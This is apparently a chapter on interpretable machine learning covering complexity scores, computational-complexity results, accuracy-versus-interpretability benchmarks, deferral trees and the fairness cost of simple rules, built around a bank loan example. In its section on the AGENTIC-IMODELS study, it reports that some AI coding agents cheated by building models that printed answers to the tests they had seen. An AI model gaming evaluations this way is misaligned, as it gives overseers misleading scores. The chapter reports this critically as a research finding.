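A test on people takes weeks to arrange and can compare only a few models, but a computer search may fit hundreds in a day. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2019), in *Quantifying Model Complexity via Functional Decomposition for Better Post-Hoc Interpretability*, ran a 500-round search over model types and settings to predict the quality of white wines. They wanted models that were simple as well as accurate, and they couldn't have recruited people to test every candidate, so they needed a formula to score any fitted model's simplicity.

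### Counting the parts

The easiest way to score simplicity is to count the model's parts, such as the nonzero weights in a linear model or the leaves of a tree. *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2022) describes the number of features as a popular and often suitable stand-in for complexity. Such counts work well for comparing two trees or two linear models, but they can't be used to compare a tree with a linear model, because nobody knows how many leaves are as hard to follow as one weight.

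In *Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees*, Jo, Aghaei and colleagues (2023) proposed a measure for all model types called decision complexity, which is the minimum number of parameters a model needs to make a prediction for a new case. For a linear model, this is the number of features, plus one if there is a constant. For a tree, it is the number of questions plus the number of leaves, and for a forest, it is the sum of its trees' counts. For a neural network, it is the number of connections between units.

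| Model | Rearrest data | Income data | Credit data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full tree of depth 3 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Logistic regression | 6 | 12 | 20 |
| Tree grown with CART | 779 | 5,101 | 329 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 700 | 1,300 | 2,100 |
| Random forest of 100 trees | 59,126 | 273,861 | 17,956 |

The top and bottom of the table look right, but the middle is odd. On the rearrest data, the CART tree has a higher count than the neural network, although Jo and colleagues themselves judged the tree easier for a person to work through.

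The rule for trees also doesn't fit the definition. A full tree of depth 3 has seven questions and eight leaves, but each prediction uses only three questions and one leaf. If the count included only that path, the tree would score 4 and be simpler than logistic regression on all three datasets. Counting the whole tree gives a score of 15, which makes it simpler only on the credit data. On the other two datasets, which model counts as simpler therefore depends on Lipton's distinction between following one path and holding the whole tree in mind.

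### Scoring what the model does

Another approach measures how a model's output responds to its inputs, without examining the model's parts, so it works for any type of model, even one that outsiders can use but not inspect. Schneider, Bischl and Thomas (2023), in *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models*, calculate the share of available features that can change the output, the share of feature pairs that interact, and the share of features with a non-monotonic effect. If debt interacts with tenure and tenure interacts with age, they also count debt and age as interacting, so that models with large groups of interacting features get worse scores.

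Molnar and colleagues also count the features a model uses. To check whether it uses a feature, they replace that feature's value with one from another case and see whether the prediction changes. With 500 test cases per feature, this method gave the right count for every tree they tried, while with ten it was off by 0.28 features on average.

Their other two scores measure how strong the interactions are and how complicated the curves are. They split the model's output into parts:

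output = average output + separate effect of each feature + remainder

The separate effects are curves like those of an additive model, and the remainder contains all the interactions. Interaction strength is the average squared remainder divided by the variance of the output, so it is zero if the curves alone reproduce the model. To measure "main effect complexity", the computer approximates each curve with straight pieces, adding pieces until they explain 95% of the curve's variation, and counts the numbers needed to describe them. A straight line and a single step each score 1. It then averages the scores, giving more weight to features whose curves vary more.

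### Three loan models scored by hand

Suppose the bank can use three features: debt ratio, years in the job and age. Neither its linear formula nor its three-leaf tree uses age. Its additive model adds the earlier three-level curve for age to the linear formula.

| Measure | Linear formula | Tree | Additive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision complexity | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Share of features used | 67% | 67% | 100% |
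| Share of pairs that interact | 0% | 33% | 0% |
| Share of features with a non-monotonic effect | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Interaction strength | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Main effect complexity | 1 | 1 | 1.02 |

Decision complexity counts the formula's two weights and constant, and the tree's two questions and three leaves. Jo and colleagues give no rule for additive models. The figure of 8 for the additive model includes the two cutoffs and three heights of the age curve.

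This calculation of the tree's interaction strength counts a refusal as 1 and an approval as 0, and assumes that the four combinations of high or low debts and short or long tenure are equally common. The separate effects of debts and tenure add up to 0.75 for applicants with high debts and short tenure, 0.25 for those with only one of these problems, and −0.25 for those with neither. The tree's actual outputs for these groups are 1, 0 and 0, so they differ from the sums by 0.25 for every applicant, and the squared difference is 0.0625. Dividing this by the variance of the output, 0.1875, gives an interaction strength of 0.33.

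The age curve has a main effect complexity of 2, because it has three levels and the measure doesn't count the first. But if debt ratios and tenure vary as much as in the earlier example of rescaled weights, age accounts for only about 2% of the total variance of the three effects. The average therefore rises only from 1 to 1.02, even though age is the only feature whose effect changes direction.

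Whether the tree or the additive model is simpler depends on the measure. The tree has fewer parts, uses fewer features and has only monotonic effects, while the additive model has no interactions. To combine the measures into one score, a developer would have to decide how many non-monotonic curves are as bad as one interaction, and the formulas don't specify this.

In every row, the linear formula is at least as simple as the tree, but people in the worksheet experiment did clearly better with trees than with logistic regression. Like a count of operations, these measures don't account for multiplication being harder than comparison.

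The table also depends on which output the bank examines. For the linear formula, the table uses the score, in which no features interact. Debt and tenure do interact in the formula's decisions, because the highest acceptable debt ratio rises with years in the job. If the bank examined both models' decisions, the formula would have the same share of interacting pairs as the tree.

Real models produce similarly odd scores. When Molnar and colleagues predicted the temperature at which materials become superconducting, a tree of depth 2 that used three features had an interaction strength of 0.22, compared with 0.25 for a random forest that used all 81 features. On data about abalone, a kind of shellfish, a tree of depth 2 that used one feature had a main effect complexity of 3.0, compared with 1.7 for a random forest. The researchers acknowledge that short trees can get bad scores because the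 measures ignore a model's structure.

Schneider and colleagues warn that a model with low values on all their measures may still be complex. An additive model made of five increasing step functions with a hundred steps each has no interactions, no non-monotonic effects and no kinks, but a reader would still have 500 steps to look at.

Interaction strength is useful for judging whether graphs of a black box's average effects apply to individual cases. If it is near zero, the graph for debt describes nearly every applicant. If it is high, debt may lower the score for some applicants even though the graph shows debt raising it on average.

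### How hard a question is to compute

Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much work problems require, offers another way to compare models. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, call one class of models more interpretable than another, for a given question, if the question is easier to compute for that class. They consider models with yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no output, and ask three questions:

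- **Smallest change:** what is the smallest number of features that would have to change to flip the output?
- **Smallest fixing set:** what is the smallest set of this applicant's features that guarantees the output, whatever the others are?
- **Number of completions:** if only some features are known, how many combinations of the rest lead to approval?

Suppose a bank gives 3 points for a steady job, 2 for savings, 2 for a guarantor and 1 for owning a home, and approves anyone with at least 4. An applicant with everything except a guarantor has 6 points. Losing the job would leave 3, so the smallest change that reverses the decision is one feature. The job and the savings give 5 points, which guarantees approval whatever the other features are. No single feature is enough, so the smallest fixing set has two features. If the bank knows only that an applicant has no steady job, the other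 three features can combine in eight ways, two of which reach 4 points.

With four features, anyone can answer these questions by trying all the combinations. Complexity theory is about how fast the work grows as models get larger. In the table, "fast" means the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. For an NP-complete problem, every known method can take time that grows much faster, for example doubling with each extra feature. The comparisons assume, as nearly all computer scientists do, that no fast method exists for these problems.

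| Question | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Smallest fixing set | NP-complete | fast | harder than NP-complete |
| Number of completions | fast | as hard as any counting problem of its kind | as hard as any counting problem of its kind |

Neural networks are never easier than trees or linear models, which agrees with the usual ranking. But finding the smallest fixing set is easier for linear models than for trees, while counting completions is easier for trees.

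In a linear model, each feature contributes its points separately, so a computer can sort the features by how much they support the decision. Removing the strongest ones first gives the smallest change, and keeping the strongest ones gives the smallest fixing set. Sorting doesn't help with counting, because many combinations of features can add up to just above or just below the threshold.

In a decision tree, every combination of feature values ends at exactly one leaf, so a computer can count the approved combinations by adding up the number at each approval leaf. To find the smallest change that would reverse an applicant's result, it compares the applicant with the path to each leaf that has the opposite answer and picks the path with the fewest differences.

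The smallest fixing set is harder to find in a tree because it has to rule out every leaf with the opposite decision at once. Suppose there are two such leaves. The applicant differs from the path to one on job and savings, and from the path to the other on job and guarantor. Fixing the job alone rules out both leaves. But a program that drops conditions one at a time might drop the job first and then have to keep both savings and guarantor. Izza and colleagues' quick method for removing redundant conditions works this way. None of the conditions it keeps can be dropped, but a different set may be shorter. Finding the shortest can mean searching a huge number of combinations.

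Counting is easier for scoring systems that use small whole numbers. With 40 features worth between −10 and 10 points each, there are over a trillion combinations but at most 801 possible totals, so a computer can add one feature at a time and record how many combinations reach each total. Even when the weights have many digits, Barceló and colleagues show that a fast method can approximate the count for a linear model to any desired accuracy. Under standard assumptions, no such method exists for neural networks. The count is of limited use to a bank, however, because it treats all combinations as equally likely, while applicants with savings are more likely to own a home.

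The table groups shallow and deep neural networks together because a few layers are enough to make the questions hard. Barceló and colleagues used a finer method and further assumptions to prove that the smallest change is harder to find for networks of 36 layers than for networks of 6. The proof works only for large differences in depth like this one, so it doesn't show that each extra layer makes a network harder to explain.

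### Questions about every applicant at once

These questions concern one applicant, but a regulator may want to know which features ever matter. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, studied the smallest set of features that determines the decision for all possible applicants. This set is harder to find than the set for a single applicant in linear models, but easier in trees and neural networks. There is a fast method for finding it in trees.

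The result for linear models is surprising because a reader can see every weight, but a nonzero weight doesn't always affect decisions. Suppose a bank gives 10 points each for a job, savings and a guarantor, and 1 point for owning a home, and approves anyone with at least 15. The first three features can add up only to 0, 10, 20 or 30, so the extra point never changes a decision. If the threshold were 11, it sometimes would. With many features and irregular weights, a computer may have to check an enormous number of totals to find out whether a small weight can ever change a decision.

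A single applicant can have exponentially many fixing sets from which no feature can be dropped, but Bassan and colleagues proved that there is only one for all applicants together. A program can therefore drop features in any order and end up with the same set. In a tree, it can quickly check whether a feature is safe to drop by comparing pairs of leaves.

The researchers take the result as evidence that linear models lack global interpretability, but the result covers only some of the questions a regulator might ask. For example, a regulator can find out whether more debt can ever help an applicant by checking only the sign of one weight.

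### A few trees or a few formulas

Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, found that when an ensemble contains few models, the difficulty of computing explanations depends greatly on whether those models are trees, as in random forests, or linear models. They examined the three questions from the 2020 paper and two more: whether a given set of features fixes the output, and how to divide the credit for an output among the features using a standard formula called Shapley values. With a fixed number of trees, fast methods exist for every question except finding the smallest set of features that fixes the output, which is NP-complete even for one tree. Two linear models are enough to make the other four questions hard. For the smallest fixing set, the proof of the highest level of difficulty uses five linear models.

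A simple case shows how two formulas can be much harder to analyze than one. Suppose one formula accepts any total of at least 100, the other accepts any total of at most 100, and the bank requires both to accept. The bank then approves only applicants whose total is exactly 100. Finding features whose weights add up to an exact total is an NP-complete problem. As with counting, this is hard only if the weights have many digits. If they are small whole numbers, a computer can solve the problem by making a table of the possible totals.

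For trees, the computer can check every combination of one leaf from each tree. Three trees with 50 leaves each give 125,000 combinations, which is easy, but ten give about 98 quadrillion. Making the trees smaller doesn't solve the problem if there can be any number of them. Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones to make computation easier. This suits someone writing a program that explains decisions, but a person who has to read the trees may prefer shallow ones.

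*Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) examines which properties of a model make such questions manageable, covering trees, decision sets, ordered lists of rules, and ensembles of all three. For a single tree, a computer can quickly find a fixing set with no redundant features. For a decision set, even this is hard, although each rule may be short. Rules can overlap, so to prove that certain facts guarantee approval, a program may have to check that at least one rule applies whatever the remaining facts are. The problem becomes manageable if there are only a few rules, however long they are. A bank that wants to explain decisions automatically should therefore limit the number of rules in a decision set before worrying about their length.

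### Ease for a computer and ease for a person

One objection is that none of this measures what people find easy. A computer can sort ten thousand weights in an instant, so a linear model with ten thousand features counts as easy to explain by this measure. Finding the smallest fixing set is NP-complete for trees in general, but anyone can find it for the bank's three-leaf tree by looking at the leaves.

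The approach also can't rank models on forward simulation, the task researchers most often give people, because calculating an output is fast for trees, linear models and neural networks. It can't separate trees from linear models on finding the smallest change that flips the output either, since this is fast for both. But people in Bin Rawshan and colleagues' wine experiment flipped the output more often with a linear model's weights than with a tree.

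Barceló and colleagues accept much of this. They present their work as a comparison between a formal notion of interpretability and common beliefs about a subjective one, and don't claim to have found the right definition. They also acknowledge that they studied only the worst case, which may be rare in practice.

A better defence is that refused applicants seldom work out the reasons themselves. The bank's software finds them, and the bank prints them in a letter. If no program can reliably find the shortest reason for a type of model, the bank can't promise to give it. The theory can therefore identify limits on automatic explanations, but only a test on people can show whether applicants understand the letter.

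### Giving the test to a language model

In *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) asked a language model the questions that researchers ask people. They wanted models that AI agents could read when analysing data on their own. They printed each fitted model as text, showed the language model only this text, and asked it how the fitted model behaves. The score was the share of 200 tests that the language model passed.

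For each test, the researchers generate artificial data from a known rule, such as "three times the first feature plus twice the second", and fit a model to it. In 43 tests, the language model has to predict an output, and in another 37 it has to make predictions for more complicated functions. In other tests, it has to identify important features (32 tests), describe how the output responds to changes (32), find an input that gives a certain output (28) or answer questions about the model's structure (28).

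Ordinary linear regression passed 69% of the 157 tests held back for the final evaluation, and a small tree with eight leaves passed 66%. The explainable boosting machine, an additive model, passed 49%. TabPFN, a large neural network for tables of data, passed 17%. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered the questions in these tests. Scores from GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.83 and 0.85, so the rankings don't depend much on which language model answers the questions.

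The scores depend on how the model is printed. People normally see the boosting machine's curves as graphs, while the language model had to read them as text. Singh and colleagues also let AI coding agents invent models with better scores. Of the ten that the researchers examined closely, eight used special ways of printing the model. One of these eight prints a single slope for each feature but makes its predictions with a more detailed calculation. Its text is short and passes many tests, but working through the printed equation gives only an approximation of the model's output.

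Some of the coding agents cheated by inventing models that printed the answers to the tests they had seen. These models did much worse on the tests the researchers had held back. Among the remaining 228 models, the scores on the two sets of tests correlated at 0.65.

The study provides good evidence that the score matters for AI agents. When four AI systems for data analysis were given ten of the new models, the average ratings of their analyses on 13 datasets rose by between 8% and 73%. GPT-4o rated the analyses by comparing them with those of human experts.

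Singh and colleagues ran no human study, so there is no direct evidence that the score measures whether people can interpret a model, and they write that it is unclear how well it does. The near tie between linear regression and the small tree doesn't match the worksheet experiment, perhaps because arithmetic is less of an obstacle for a language model than for a person. As language models improve, they may also pass the tests on models that no person could follow.

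Research on explanations of language models provides some indirect evidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites earlier findings that an automated agent can approximate how well people predict a model from its explanations. The paper measures how much more accurately the agent predicts with explanations than without them, which corrects for what the agent could have guessed anyway. But *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models can bypass the explanations, so a good score might not show that the explanations helped.

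The bank could check the method on its own models by giving a language model the same questions its loan officers have already answered. *On Behavioral Alignment of Model-Code and Human-Code Understandability via Behavioral Proxies* (2026) uses this design for program code, with comprehension questions from a study of human readers. If the language model and the officers do well on questions about the same versions of the loan model, the bank could use the language model to screen a long list of candidates and test only the best few on people.

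## What simplicity costs in accuracy and fairness

Once the bank has a short list of models its officers can follow, it needs to know what it would give up by choosing one over the most accurate black box it can train. Researchers have argued about this for 25 years.

### Breiman's dilemma

Leo Breiman, a statistician who helped develop CART and later invented random forests, thought that simple models are usually less accurate than complex ones. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) divided statisticians into two cultures. One, which he put at 98% of the profession, assumes a formula for how the data are produced, often a linear one, and estimates its weights. The other treats that process as unknown and looks for any algorithm that predicts well. Breiman sided with the second and judged models by their accuracy on cases held back from training.

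Breiman formed this view over years of consulting. In the 1970s, he worked on predicting ozone levels in Los Angeles 12 hours ahead from more than 450 weather measurements. The team used large linear regressions with squared and interaction terms, but the project failed because the final model gave too many false alarms. Another project was to detect chlorine in chemical compounds from the weights of their fragments. Linear methods were hard to adapt to this data, but a decision tree that could choose from 1,500 yes-or-no questions was right 95% of the time.

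Breiman also distrusted the usual checks on linear models. In a simulation with seven features, standard tests did not reject a linear model until the true relation was extremely curved, so a statistician could easily rely on a formula that fitted badly.

Breiman called the conflict between simplicity and accuracy the Occam dilemma. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) quotes passages in which he gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but only a B for prediction, and wrote that simple functions "do not make the most accurate predictors".

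### Why noise makes room for simple models

Rudin thinks Breiman was wrong about most tabular data, where each feature is meaningful by itself, like age or income. The claim covers only noisy outcomes, where people with identical features can have different results.

Rudin came to this view through a project that began in 2007. It predicted fires and explosions in New York's manholes from repair tickets and from cable records that went back to the 1880s. Support vector machines and boosting, which adds up many small models that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, did no better than logistic regression. The power company's engineers could discuss the logistic regression with the researchers, and the engineers' comments exposed problems in the data. Fixing these problems made the predictions more accurate.

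Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO), had told Breiman something similar in a published comment on the 2001 paper. On one credit dataset, Hoadley's models performed equally well with anywhere from 27 to 36 features, and a scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman replied that this was an exception. (A scorecard with 27 features is also much longer than any formula in the experiments on people.)

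The explanation for such results starts with the fact that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. He used it to argue against linear models, since nobody can tell which of several equally good formulas describes the world. Rudin uses it to argue that at least one of the good models is probably simple.

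Suppose the bank sorts its applicants into 20 groups of equal size and approves or refuses each group as a whole, which allows about a million possible policies. If everyone in a group behaves alike, a wrong decision about one group lowers accuracy by five percentage points, so every other policy is more than one point worse than the best. Now suppose that ten of the groups are almost evenly split, with 51% of borrowers repaying and 49% defaulting. A wrong decision about one of these lowers accuracy by only 5% × (0.51 − 0.49), or 0.1 points. The bank can therefore decide all ten either way and stay within one point of the best policy, which gives it 1,024 policies to choose from.

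A simple policy now has a much better chance of being good enough, because it only has to get the ten clear-cut groups right. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019), by Semenova, Rudin and Parr, uses a measure called the Rashomon ratio, the share of models under consideration that are nearly as good as the best. In this example, the ratio rises from about one in a million to one in a thousand. The researchers want to prove that a good simple model exists before anyone searches for one, because the search can take a lot of computing.

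Noise also affects training. A flexible model learns chance patterns in noisy past data and then does worse on new cases, so its developers have to restrict it, which makes it more like the simple models.

But noise alone is not enough, because simple models must also be able to approximate the complicated ones. If the ten clear-cut groups formed a chequerboard of debt and tenure, with refused groups on all sides of every approved group, no short rule would get them right, however noisy the other ten were. Noise also depends on what the bank records. A default that looks random in a model with two features may be predictable from the borrower's bank balance.

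### Two meanings of "simple"

Part of the disagreement is about what "simple" means. Rudin suspects that Breiman meant linear models and trees grown with CART, whereas Rudin includes anything that fits on an index card or a sheet of paper, such as additive models and trees found by an optimal search. These can be much more accurate. For example, an additive model, unlike a linear one, can fit the bank's U-shaped default rates by age. Rudin doesn't know of any model in criminal justice or health care where a straight line for age would be appropriate.

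Under the wider definition, simple models are more accurate but harder to read. The additive model of pneumonia deaths, for example, took 56 graphs to show. Rudin and colleagues accept that there is almost always a trade-off between accuracy and sparsity, particularly in extremely small models, but they deny a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. They define interpretability by whatever constraints help people in a given field understand a model, a definition so flexible that their claim is hard to refute. A more useful question for the bank is how much accuracy it would lose by setting a particular limit, such as ten features or eight leaves.

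### What the benchmarks found

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven commonly used machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets. They fitted models 68,500 times to tune each kind properly, and concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability for tabular data. This is good evidence that black-box models aren't automatically more accurate, though an additive model may still be somewhat less accurate on a particular dataset.

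*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an earlier finding by the statistician David Hand that simple models often had more than 90% of the predictive power of much more complex ones. For example, if approving everyone is right 80% of the time and the best model is right 90% of the time, a simple model that achieves nine-tenths of that 10-point improvement is right 89% of the time. Whether the remaining percentage point matters depends on how serious a mistake is.

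Billa and colleagues compared sixteen interpretable methods on 137 datasets with numerical outcomes and 79 with yes-or-no outcomes, all from real applications. Their benchmark shows how much accuracy people lose by choosing one interpretable model over another. It included no black boxes, so it can't show how much accuracy people lose by choosing an interpretable model instead of a black box.

For numerical outcomes, the methods fell into three groups:

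| Group | Methods |
|---|---|
| Most accurate | Explainable boosting machines (additive models built from small trees) |
| Middle | Symbolic regression, additive models with curves from a neural network, polynomial regression with an L1 penalty |
| Least accurate | Linear models, decision trees, prediction from the most similar past cases |

Symbolic regression searches for a short formula made from operations such as multiplication, logarithms and sines. It ranked below the boosting machines, but the difference in their scores was not significant. It did especially well on small datasets and relatively worse on large ones. The researchers think its penalty on long formulas was too strict, because the formulas stayed short even when there were enough data to support longer ones. A lack of time does not seem to explain the pattern, since tripling the time limit hardly changed the accuracy.

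For yes-or-no outcomes, the boosting machines did slightly better than the other methods, and naive Bayes, which treats features as independent, did clearly worse. The researchers couldn't rank logistic regression, trees and the remaining methods because their results overlapped so much. They also couldn't predict from a dataset's size, balance or noise which method would do best on it, so a bank that wants to predict defaults has to try several.

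Making models smaller reduced their accuracy surprisingly little. Linear regression with an L1 penalty used fewer features than ordinary linear regression, with no significant difference in accuracy. GOSDT, which searches for an optimal decision tree, produced much smaller trees than the ordinary method and was only slightly less accurate. Requiring models to be linear reduced accuracy more, at least for numerical outcomes, because linear models did badly when the true relation was curved.

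In this benchmark, GOSDT's better search made the trees smaller but not more accurate, which also counts against part of Rudin's case. Rudin attributes the B that Breiman gave trees for accuracy to CART's crude search, and argues that an accurate small tree may exist even if CART can't find it.

GOSDT took about a hundred times as long to train as an ordinary tree. Billa and colleagues call such delays an "interpretability tax". But they capped the final training of every model at five minutes, so the delay would hardly matter to a bank that refits its model once a month. It matters more to someone who has to fit thousands of models.

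The simplest models did relatively better when the test cases were unlike the training cases. The researchers removed a quarter of the range of outcomes from the training data, such as the most expensive houses, and tested the models on that quarter. Trees and polynomial regression fell in the rankings, while linear regression with an L1 penalty held up better. The three most accurate methods still ranked highest.

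### Where a simple model costs the most

Rudin doesn't extend the noise argument to images or language. A photograph of a chair always contains a chair, so there is little of the noise that would make different models equally good, and enormous neural networks dominate these fields. Rudin and colleagues argue that some neural networks for images, such as those that compare a picture with known examples, are interpretable without being less accurate. But these networks are interpretable in a different sense, since nobody could work through their calculations by hand.

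Some tabular data have little noise too. *Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability* (Heile, Seltzer and colleagues, 2026), which Rudin co-wrote, compares a single small tree with XGBoost, a popular black box that adds up the predictions of many trees. XGBoost was more accurate on 16 of the 17 datasets in the main comparison. The median gap was 1.5 percentage points, and the largest was 6.6. The table shows five of the datasets.

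| Dataset | Accuracy of single tree | Accuracy of XGBoost | Tree's errors for every 100 by XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey on healthy ageing | 80.3% | 80.0% | 99 |
| Home-equity loans | 70.5% | 71.2% | 102 |
| Wine | 83.4% | 88.6% | 146 |
| Spam emails | 92.5% | 95.3% | 158 |
| Phishing | 95.3% | 97.3% | 177 |

The loan data fit Rudin's account well. Nobody can predict very accurately who will repay, and the small tree does almost as well as the black box. On the phishing data, the tree's accuracy is two percentage points lower than the black box's, which means it makes 77% more mistakes. When data have little noise, comparing errors is better than comparing accuracies.

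These figures measure what is lost by using one small tree, which is not the only readable model. An additive model might lose less, especially where the tree has to approximate smooth trends with steps.

### Letting small trees pass on the hard cases

Heile and colleagues propose a compromise for data where the gap is large. Small trees decide the cases they can handle and pass the rest to a black box. Each leaf of such a tree can approve, refuse or defer, and the training algorithm tries to minimise

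errors + η × number of cases passed on + τ × number of questions

where η is the charge for giving up a readable decision and τ is the charge for a longer tree. Suppose η is 0.05 and a leaf contains 100 past loans. If the tree would get 12 of them wrong and the black box 4, passing them on costs 4 + 5 = 9, which is less than 12, so the leaf defers. If the tree would get only 8 wrong, it keeps them.

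The deferred cases go to a second small tree before any reach the black box. The algorithm trains this tree mainly on those cases and gives other cases less weight the further they are from the deferred ones. The second tree decides as many cases as it can and passes on the rest, and there can be more trees after it. In an example with bicycle rental data, the two trees have 13 leaves in total.

When the method deferred at most a quarter of cases to the black box, accuracy rose from 92.5% to 95.0% on the spam data and from 83.4% to 87.9% on the wine data, close to XGBoost on both. When it deferred about 40%, it came within two points of XGBoost on all 25 datasets tested. That margin is easy to meet, since a single tree with no deferral already does so on 11 of the 17 datasets in the main comparison.

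A bank that already has a decision tree may not need a new algorithm to choose which cases to defer to a black box. In *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees*, Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026) grew an ordinary CART tree and then chose which of its leaves should defer. Across 15 real datasets, this method's average error was within 0.6 percentage points of two methods that plan for deferral while building the tree. It did worse on artificial data in which the black box was much more accurate for some kinds of case than for others.

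Schwartz and colleagues also tried the idea on photographs of birds. A neural network first identified features that people can name, and a tree of depth 8 then used them to classify the bird or defer. It matched the accuracy of a system that used a 60,000-parameter network for this last step, and decided 57% of the cases itself. In those cases people can read the tree's part of the reasoning, but a black box still identifies the features in the picture.

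The main drawback of deferral is that the people who may most need an explanation don't get one. Applicants with clear-cut finances get a decision from the tree, which they can check, while borderline applicants get one from the black box. Those black-box decisions are also the least reliable. Heile and colleagues found that the black box's error rate on deferred cases could be more than ten times the tree's error rate on the cases the tree kept. A bank may do better to send deferred cases to an experienced loan officer.

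### Measuring the price on one's own data

Because the gap varies so much between datasets, the bank should measure it on its own 2,000 past loans. Like Billa and colleagues, it can use half of the loans to fit each model, a quarter to choose settings such as tree depth, and a quarter to test the model, then rotate the quarters until it has used every loan for testing once.

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* recommends starting with linear models and trees and moving up through additive models to show the gain from each step. The bank should finish with one or two strong black boxes, such as XGBoost, and tune every model with equal care, because a badly tuned black box would hide any accuracy lost by choosing a simpler model. The bank should also fit its preferred type of model at several sizes, say with 5, 10 and 20 features, to see where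 extra features stop helping.

Suppose that, out of 2,000 loans, only the best additive model is right on 60 and only the black box is right on 80. On the other 1,860, the two models are both right or both wrong. The black box is ahead by 20 loans, or one percentage point. The standard error of that gap is √(60 + 80) / 2,000, or about 0.6 points, so the true gap could easily be anywhere from zero to about two points. The range should be slightly wider because the four rounds of testing share training data. More past loans would narrow this range.

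The bank can then convert the gap into money. If it handles 10,000 applications a year and a wrong decision costs it $3,000 on average, a gap of two percentage points costs $600,000 a year. That may or may not be worth paying for a model that staff can check. The bank should also fit the models to older loans and test them on the most recent year to see whether the gap persists when conditions change.

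Comparing models on fixed records leaves out the advantage that people can correct readable models. Rudin and colleagues argue that interpretability often improves accuracy over a whole project because it exposes faults in the data, as it did with the manholes. A comparison on fixed records can even give a faulty model the higher score, as it would if the original pneumonia model and a doctor's corrected version were tested on records from the same hospitals.

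### When a simpler model is less fair

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, argue that simplifying a model can make it both less accurate and less fair. People often hope for the opposite on fairness, because anyone can check a simple model for bias. The paper gives the example of a college that stops reading admissions essays. Disadvantaged students who write excellent essays lose the chance to show their skill. And if disadvantaged students write fewer strong essays on average, because their schools had less money, the college now has a reason to use a student's background as a substitute for the essay.

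Suppose a bank has 200 applicants, half of them from a disadvantaged group, and enough money for 50 loans. The chance of repayment depends only on whether an applicant has a steady job and savings.

| | Chance of repayment | Advantaged group | Disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job and savings | 90% | 40 | 10 |
| Job only | 70% | 30 | 20 |
| Savings only | 50% | 20 | 30 |
| Neither | 30% | 10 | 40 |

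To keep its model simple, the bank ignores savings. It now can't distinguish between the 100 applicants with jobs, so it chooses 50 of them at random. On average, 40 of the 50 loans are repaid and 15 go to the disadvantaged group.

The bank could improve both repayment and the disadvantaged group's share of loans by first lending to the ten disadvantaged applicants who have a job and savings, then choosing the other 40 at random from the remaining applicants with jobs. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that, under their assumptions, every simple rule has a more complicated alternative that is at least as good on both measures however many applicants the bank accepts, and better on both for some number of loans.

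They also prove that ignoring information gives the bank a reason to discriminate. Among applicants with jobs, 81% of the advantaged group would repay, compared with 77% of the disadvantaged group, because more of the advantaged applicants have savings. A bank that cared only about repayment would therefore lend to the advantaged group first. If the bank also knew which applicants had savings, knowing their group would not help it predict repayment any better.

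| Rule for choosing 50 applicants | Loans repaid | Loans to disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|
| Job only | 40.0 | 15.0 |
| Disadvantaged applicants with both first, then job only | 40.6 | 18.9 |
| Job, with the advantaged group first | 40.7 | 0 |
| Job and savings, ignoring group | 45.0 | 10.0 |

Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite a field experiment on "ban the box" laws, which stop employers from asking job applicants about criminal records. Racial gaps in callbacks widened where the laws took effect, possibly because employers who could no longer see the records relied more on race.

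The proofs assume that applicants with the same features are equally likely to repay whichever group they belong to, and that the better the features, the more the advantaged group outnumbers the disadvantaged one. They also assume that no two different sets of applicants have exactly the same average by coincidence. The round numbers in the example break this condition, but the calculations still hold. A model counts as simple if it fixes the values of some features, ignores the rest and gives everyone who matches the same score. This definition covers decision trees and models that drop features.

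The improved rule uses group membership, which the law often forbids. In the example, no rule that ignores group can improve both repayment and equity. If the bank considers savings, five more loans are repaid but the disadvantaged group receives five fewer, so the bank must choose between the two. Kleinberg and Mullainathan note that the simple rule can also be more equitable than the full score in their example. In reply to the legal objection, they say that group membership may mean something like living in a poor area, which admissions offices already consider, and that lawmakers should know what is lost by forbidding its use.

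The proofs also assume that someone knows each applicant's true chance of repayment. A real bank has to estimate it from past loans, and with many features and noisy outcomes, a complicated rule may not reliably find the hidden strong applicants. Rudin and colleagues add that it is much harder to tell whether a black box is biased than whether an interpretable model is. Anyone can see that the bank's simple rule leaves out savings and ask why. Kleinberg and Mullainathan accept that simple rules may be easier to audit, and present their result as a disadvantage to weigh against that benefit.

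Their definition of simplicity also excludes linear formulas that are easy to follow. In the example, the chance of repayment is exactly 30%, plus 40 percentage points for having a job and 20 for having savings. This formula gives each of the four kinds of applicant a different score and creates no reason to consider anyone's group. The harm in the example comes from dropping a feature rather than from using a linear formula.

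Before dropping a feature, the bank should therefore check whose decisions would change. Here, ignoring savings lowers the chance of a loan from 100% to 50% for the ten strongest disadvantaged applicants and raises it from zero to 50% for the twenty who have only a job. The group's total rises from 10 loans to 15, so counting only loans per group would not reveal that some applicants lost out.

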